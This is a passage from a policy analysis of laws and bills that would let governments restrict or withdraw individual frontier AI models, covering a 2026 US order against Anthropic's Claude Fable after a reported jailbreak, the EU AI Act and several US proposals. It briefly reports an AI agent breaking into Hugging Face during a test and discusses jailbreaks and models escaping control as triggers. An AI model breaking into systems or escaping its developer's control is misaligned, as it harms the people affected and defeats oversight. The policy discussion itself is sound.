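| Level | First day, 12 June | After the fix, about 1 July | Much later or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | That the department had issued the order | Nothing further | Nothing |
| Terms | The models, the licence requirement, the legal provisions and a date for review | The list of exempt organisations, Anthropic's commitments and the conditions for restoring controls | Nothing |
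| Reasons | An unverified outside report of a way round Fable's safeguards, and concern about foreign military intelligence | What testers concluded, and why officials now thought the risk acceptable | Intelligence sources |
| Technical evidence | Nothing | A general account of the technique, how well the new safeguard blocked it and how other models compared | Working prompts, exploit code and details of unpatched flaws |

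Officials would have had to wait a few hours on the first day, until Anthropic had switched the models off, so that nobody could rush to try the jailbreak. After that, a short statement of reasons would have carried little risk, since an unnamed official told a reporter about the jailbreak that evening. An official statement would have given Anthropic and its customers definite reasons to respond to.

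Officials had not yet confirmed the report, but they could have said so publicly and given a date by which testers would examine it. That would have been fairer than leaving customers to imagine the worst. Publishing a false accusation could have hurt Anthropic, but the shutdown had already hurt it.

Whether the government should have published Amazon's name is harder to decide. It could have kept the name secret at first so that other companies would not hesitate to report dangers. Amazon had invested in Anthropic, but it also sells its own AI models, so the public had a legitimate interest in eventually learning who prompted the order. Publishing the name along with the testers' conclusions would have let people judge the warning on its merits.

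Some of the technical material should stay secret for as long as attackers could use it. A prompt that defeats one model's safeguards may also work on future models, whereas a software flaw stops being sensitive once most users have installed the patch. Independent experts could still examine the material in confidence, which would test the government's judgment better than publishing it would.

Announcing a direction immediately could expose the developer's plans if officials issued it before a launch. A legislature might therefore let officials delay the public notice until the launch or for 60 days, whichever came first, provided they told congressional committees at once. A much longer delay could outlast the model's commercial life.

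### Whether requests should be covered

A duty to publish directions gives officials one more reason to make informal requests instead. The five senators were already worried about informal pressure. In their seventh question, they asked what legal authority officials rely on when they stipulate changes to a model "formally or informally", including when they raise the prospect of export controls. They also asked how officials keep a record that complies with public records laws.

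A legislature could require officials to put certain requests in writing and publish them on the same timetable as directions. The US Federal Communications Commission already has a similar rule for lobbyists. In many proceedings, anyone who lobbies it privately must file a public summary of what they said, usually within two business days.

A duty to publish would have to be narrow, because testers might hesitate to mention a problem they had just found if officials had to publish every conversation with a developer. The duty could cover any request to delay, limit or withdraw a particular model, to change what it will do, or to add or remove particular users. It would not apply when a tester reports a flaw and leaves the developer to decide what to do about it.

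A published record would have shown who asked OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6, when they asked, and whether officials had to approve each partner. Without one, the public had to choose between Altman's memo about customer-by-customer approval and the White House's statement that it required no permission.

Officials may break a publication rule, and a developer that wants a favour in return may help them. Congress could discourage this by requiring developers to report requests too, protecting government and company employees who reveal unreported ones, and forbidding any penalty for refusing a request that officials did not put in writing. Some phone calls would still go unrecorded, but an official who made one would be breaking the law and relying on the company not to reveal it. In 2026, no publication rule prohibited such calls.

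## Laws and bills that authorise release directions

Unlike the United States, the European Union has a law designed to stop the release of individual AI models. Article 93 of its AI Act (2024) lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, tell a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model. This category covers models that can perform a wide range of tasks, including every frontier model.

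### Article 93 of the EU AI Act

The Commission "requests" these measures under Article 93, but they are directions because each one names a developer, specifies an act, has a legal basis and carries a large penalty for non-compliance. The Commission can fine a developer that fails to comply up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $30 billion, the maximum would be $900 million.

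The Commission may act where this is "necessary and appropriate", and the Act does not specify what evidence it needs before ordering a withdrawal. The Act is stricter about a milder step, because the Commission can require a developer to reduce a model's risks only if the Commission's own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about a risk at European level. This difference may matter less in court, since EU law requires such measures to be proportionate and a withdrawal needs a stronger justification than an order to reduce risks.

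The Commission may first open a formal dialogue with the developer. If the developer offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make the developer's promises legally binding and declare the matter closed. Anthropic's deal with the US Commerce Department in June 2026 was less certain, because Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the right to restore the controls if circumstances changed.

A developer is entitled to know the exact grounds for a measure and normally has at least ten working days to respond. In urgent cases the Commission can act first and hear the developer afterwards. The developer can ask the EU's courts to annul the measure, but suing does not suspend it. The Act sets no time limit on a withdrawal.

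Article 93 contains no provision on publication, so customers could mistake a restriction that the Commission imposed before a European launch for a delay that the developer chose.

Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since 2 August 2025, but under its timetable the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, but this grace period does not cover Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, which came out later. When the US government restricted Fable in June, the Commission did not yet have its own power to do so.

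### California and New York

Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act lets officials block a release. SB 53 is in force, and RAISE takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and both states enforce these duties mainly through fines. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on regulating frontier models in this way.

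Legislators in both states had tried to go further. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have forbidden developers to release models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The New York legislature's original version of RAISE contained a similar prohibition, but amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul removed it. Florida is now trying to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

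### The American proposals

By early December 2026, members of Congress had made several proposals for an express federal power and Anthropic had drafted one, but none had become law. The table compares these proposals with Article 93. A dash marks a point missing from the summaries by sponsors, journalists and lawyers, though the full text may cover it.

| Law or proposal | Who may act | Trigger and proof | Time limit | Route to court | Publication |
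|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 93 (in force) | European Commission | Measure is "necessary and appropriate" | None | EU courts, after the measure | No duty |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Commerce Secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk, on a preliminary determination and then a written finding | 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 | Federal court in Washington, once an order is final | Final orders, renewals and rescissions, with redactions |
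| MONITOR Act | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Model lacks approval | Until approval | – | – |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Commerce Secretary | Unacceptable danger, or serious and immediate danger for an emergency order | – | – | – |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security Department | An incident of a covered kind | – | – | – |
| American AI Security Act | National Security Agency (NSA) reviews the model | Every covered model, before release | 30 days, with one possible extension of 30 | – | – |
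| Anthropic's draft bill | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Foreseeable, near-term risk of over $1 billion in damage or over 50 deaths or serious injuries | – | A judge decides before the model is halted | – |

### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. Section 8 of the July text (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". An order could cover the model's development and internal use as well as its release. It could also apply only to certain users or purposes, for example by blocking access for everyone except hospitals.

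The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) defines the trigger, an imminent catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also occur in one of three ways: the model helps someone develop or release a weapon (including biological, chemical, radiological, nuclear and cyber weapons), it commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or it escapes its developer's or user's control. The risk is imminent if it is present or impending.

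An earlier draft from June did not require the harm to come from a single incident, as FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* noted. Adding that requirement narrows the power. If a model helped criminals steal $10 million from each of 200 companies, the losses would total $2 billion, but the Secretary might have to treat the thefts as 200 separate incidents.

Another limit in the FRONTIER Act is that, when the danger is that a model helps someone build a weapon, the help must be "not otherwise publicly available". This would have mattered in June, because Anthropic argued that weaker models could find the same software flaws as the jailbroken Fable. That argument had no clear legal relevance under the export rules, but under the Act it would bear on whether the Secretary had the power to act.

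The Secretary can begin with a provisional order, based on a preliminary determination. The Secretary must first give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary explains in writing that the danger is too urgent to allow this. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days, and the Secretary cannot impose a similar one unless the facts are materially different. A final order requires a written finding that states its factual basis. It lasts up to 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it any number of times by making a new finding.

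Every order must describe the conditions for lifting it and any repair that would remove the danger. If the developer applies to have an order lifted, the Secretary must answer within 14 days. Lutnick's June letters gave Anthropic neither the conditions nor a deadline.

The developer can also ask for a hearing within ten days of receiving a provisional order. The Secretary must decide the case within 30 days of that request, hand over all the information behind the order, and show that "adequate evidence" supports it. Section 8 does not define adequate evidence. An official chosen by the Secretary may run the hearing, in which case the department would be judging its own decision.

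Apart from constitutional claims, no court can consider a provisional order until the Secretary has issued a final one. The Secretary could avoid this review by letting the provisional order expire, so an order as short as the one against Anthropic could begin and end without any court deciding whether the evidence justified it. Once an order is final, the developer can sue in the federal district court in Washington, which must set a timetable within ten days. The judge can overturn the order if it is arbitrary or unlawful, but not merely because the judge would have weighed the risk differently.

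A company that disobeys an order faces a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day. People who deliberately break an order, or get others to do so, can go to prison for up to ten years. Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, an order also covers later models trained largely on the restricted model's outputs. This would stop a developer from evading an order through distillation, but it would do little about a foreign rival with no connection to the developer.

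#### The exclusivity clause and its gap

Under Section 8, federal officials, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk only by following that section. Restrictions imposed on that ground in any other way would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue to stop them. The clause covers any action with the "purpose or effect" of limiting or setting conditions on a release, which might include some informal pressure. To challenge such pressure, a developer would still have to be willing to sue, even if it wanted to keep officials' goodwill.

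Whether the clause applies depends on the reason for the restriction. In June, Lutnick cited the risk that foreign military-intelligence users would obtain Anthropic's models. A later Secretary could give that reason again, deny that it was related to catastrophic risk, and keep using export controls. A judge might look behind the stated reason, since the clause also applies when catastrophic risk is a substantial part of the reason. But Congress could close the gap more reliably by extending the clause to every federal restriction on a model's release, with listed exceptions such as sanctions and ordinary procurement.

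#### What the FRONTIER Act would make public

The Secretary must publish each final order, including the written finding and any accompanying technical assessment. In principle, this covers all four levels of publication, far more than the Commerce Department published in June. The Secretary can redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify the redactions.

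The publication requirements are weakest for provisional orders. The Secretary need not publish a provisional order when issuing it, although four congressional committees must receive a copy within three days. If the Secretary later lifts the order, the written decision must be published. If the order simply expires, the public may never hear of it from the government. Section 8 sets no deadline for publishing final orders. It does not forbid the developer to talk about an order, so a company could announce one, as Anthropic did.

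Congress could fix most of this by requiring a short public notice of every provisional order, with a delay if the model has not yet launched.

### Approval and review before release

Democratic Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would create a licensing system for advanced models, which independent organisations rather than government staff would assess. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the Act would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. The White House would dispute this, because it denies that companies need its permission.

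Members of Congress have already proposed licensing AI. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed in 2025, would bar developers from deploying an advanced system until it met safety criteria from a programme run by the Energy Department, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a further-reaching framework, not yet a bill, that would require AI companies to hold a federal charter to operate and to get separate approval to release high-risk systems.

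The SAFE AI Act, sponsored by Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, combines advance testing with emergency orders. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three main bills. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

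In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs describes the emergency power as "targeted" and meant for serious and immediate danger. Evaluators already familiar with a model could check a reported jailbreak much faster than officials did in June. But they might also make the government overconfident in its own judgment, especially if the Secretary could overrule them.

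Senator Mark Warner has proposed a different law with the same name, under which NIST would lead model testing, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. According to MeriTalk, developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before first releasing it, and again before deploying it after a substantial modification. The NSA would have 30 days to look for serious cyber, chemical, biological or radiological dangers, and could take up to 30 more. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway.

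The deadline protects developers from the indefinite delays that licensing can cause, but how well it works as a safety measure depends on whether the agency has enough staff. OpenAI has proposed a similar deadline for mandatory tests by the Commerce Department's centre, though the testers could not block a model even if they finished on time. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) observed that such a requirement is effective only to the extent that the centre can keep up with every release. The NSA is much larger, but it would still need people who can test frontier models.

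The recommendations could also amount to a veto. If the NSA recommended a safeguard that nobody yet knew how to build, the developer might be unable to release the model even though the agency had met its deadline. This risk would depend largely on whether the developer could challenge a recommendation and see the evidence for it, which an intelligence agency may want to classify.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

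A bill from Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of a system already in use. It would also require companies to keep the technical means to obey. The department would have to consult the Commerce Department and intelligence officials first, and defying an emergency order would cost a company up to $20 million a day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

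The Act might miss some of the cases that worry its sponsors. They introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face. That breach began in an internal test and involved an unreleased model, whereas the Act covers systems that a company offers to others and incidents that occur outside structured testing.

The Act might also fail to cover new models. It covers a system only if its training cost more than $100 million in computing and, where the operator offers it to others, the operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A newly launched model would have no revenue from the previous year. Unless the department could count a whole family of models as one system, it would have no power over the newest model during the period when outsiders are most likely to discover unknown dangers.

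### Anthropic's draft bill and Amodei's outline

Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises a draft bill that Anthropic shared privately with members of Congress. Under the bill, only the Commerce Department could seek to block a model's release or use, by asking a federal judge in Washington, and all other federal agencies would lose any power to suspend the model. The government could block a model only if it could foresee that the model might soon cause over $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or escape from its developer's control.

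Baker Botts points out that the incidents AI companies have disclosed so far did not cause damage on this scale. The power could still be useful, because the test concerns what a model could soon do rather than what it has already done. Proving what a model could soon do would be the harder problem. In June, officials had one company's report of a jailbreak and little time to estimate how much damage it could cause. A judge might well have refused to halt Fable on that evidence.

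Anthropic has an interest in a high threshold, because it lost 18 days of sales to an order that its draft would have prevented. But the draft's thresholds are close to those in the FRONTIER Act, so they are not unusual. The main concession to developers is that officials must go to a judge before they act.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a broader plan on 30 November, which he called an early outline of possible legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* lists its main parts:

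- Developers would assess a model's risks before they trained it or used it internally.
- Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block those it considered unsafe.
- Evaluators would work inside AI companies with access similar to an employee's.
- A company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor.
- Companies would have to meet safety thresholds before making their models more capable.

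Only the power to block a model is a direction. The other parts are general rules, which would also apply before public release. The waiting period is meant for the stage when a company could be using a dangerous model to build the next one. Officials who can act only on a public release cannot intervene at that stage. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would also cover internal use, but only after the Secretary had found an imminent catastrophic risk.

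Amodei opposes a general pause. Representative Greg Casar replied that slowing down is not enough and that Congress should ban AI too powerful for humans to control. He and Senator Bernie Sanders have introduced a bill that would impose a general ban, but it would not create a power to direct an individual developer.

### A jailbreak two days after launch

Suppose a developer releases a frontier model on 1 March. On 3 March a security company reports a jailbreak that makes the model write working attacks on hospital software. The developer refuses to withdraw the model, saying that the jailbreak is narrow and that older models can write similar attacks.

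Under the FRONTIER Act's July text, the Commerce Secretary could issue a provisional order that day if there was no time to hear the developer first. Congressional committees would receive a copy by 6 March. If the developer requested a hearing on 4 March, the Secretary would have until 3 April to decide. The developer could present its evidence about older models, and the department would have to respond to it. The developer could not take that evidence to court until the Secretary issued a final order, which could be a month after it lost its product.

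The developer might get the model back sooner by fixing the jailbreak. If it had a fix by 10 March and applied to have the order lifted, the Secretary would have to answer by 24 March. This procedure is reasonable for a developer that accepts there is a problem, but less useful to one that thinks the government is wrong, because the quickest way to have the order lifted is to comply with it.

Under Anthropic's draft, the model would stay online on 3 March unless a judge acted. An outside evaluator who identified one of the listed kinds of risk would have up to 72 hours to report it to the Commerce Department, though officials could also respond to the security company's warning. In an emergency, federal judges can normally grant a temporary restraining order within a day, sometimes before hearing the other side. If the draft allowed this, the delay might be short. The department would still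 have to argue that the jailbreak could plausibly contribute to a disaster, and attackers could use the model in the meantime. The court case would normally be public from the start, unless the judge sealed it to avoid publicising the jailbreak.

The American AI Security Act would have applied mainly before 1 March. The NSA might have found the jailbreak, but testing before launch missed the one that Amazon's researchers found in Fable. MeriTalk describes no power to recall a model that has passed review, so officials would probably turn to export controls again. If the developer's fix counted as a substantial modification, it might need another NSA review before customers could get the safer version.

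The FRONTIER Act allows a fast enough response for this case, but Anthropic's draft is better in leaving the decision to a judge. Congress could combine them by letting the Secretary suspend a model for about a week and requiring a judge's approval for anything longer. Officials would have time to test the jailbreak, and a developer with good evidence would not have to wait a month for an independent hearing. A week offline could still hurt a company badly if the warning proved false, which is a reason to keep the harm threshold high even for the first order.

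### Prospects after the midterm elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. They will hold at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

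| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | In the House Energy and Commerce Committee, while Trahan promotes a revised version |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced in the Senate on 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft |
| AI Kill Switch Act | In the House Homeland Security Committee |
| American AI Security Act | In the House Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees |
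| Anthropic's draft | Shared with members of Congress, not introduced |

Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and thought the Act could form part of a larger bill ready for a vote in December. After the elections Trahan began to rework the Act, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. The two differ partly over state laws. The July text would have overridden the rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting in California, New York and Illinois, and would have stopped states from requiring outside approval before release. Trahan's revision would override only weaker state laws, so states could demand more than the federal government does, and a developer might have to meet release conditions set by several governments.

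Lieu wants Congress to pass the AI Kill Switch Act before January. If that fails, he should still have a good chance of getting a vote on it later, because he will become the fourth-ranking Democrat in the House in January. Some Republicans also support the idea. Brett Guthrie, who chairs the Energy and Commerce Committee until the new Congress begins, said in October that he favoured a kill switch for models that "go rogue" (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*).

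Senate leaders from both parties have also discussed a power to block unsafe models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report on talks between the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. The proposal would have let developers challenge a decision in federal court, but the senators had not settled how much power the government should have or published any text. Later that month, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two other AI safety bills.

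Democrats would need at least four Republican senators to pass most bills, because overcoming a filibuster takes 60 votes. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Trump has resisted anything that could hinder the industry and has encouraged companies to police themselves. If he vetoed a bill, its supporters would need two-thirds of each chamber to override the veto, including about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

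A narrow emergency power is more likely to become law than licensing, because several Republicans have already sponsored or endorsed one. It could also start sooner. Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the Act's other measures would take effect after 18 months, which would be July 2028 even if Congress passed it in January 2027.
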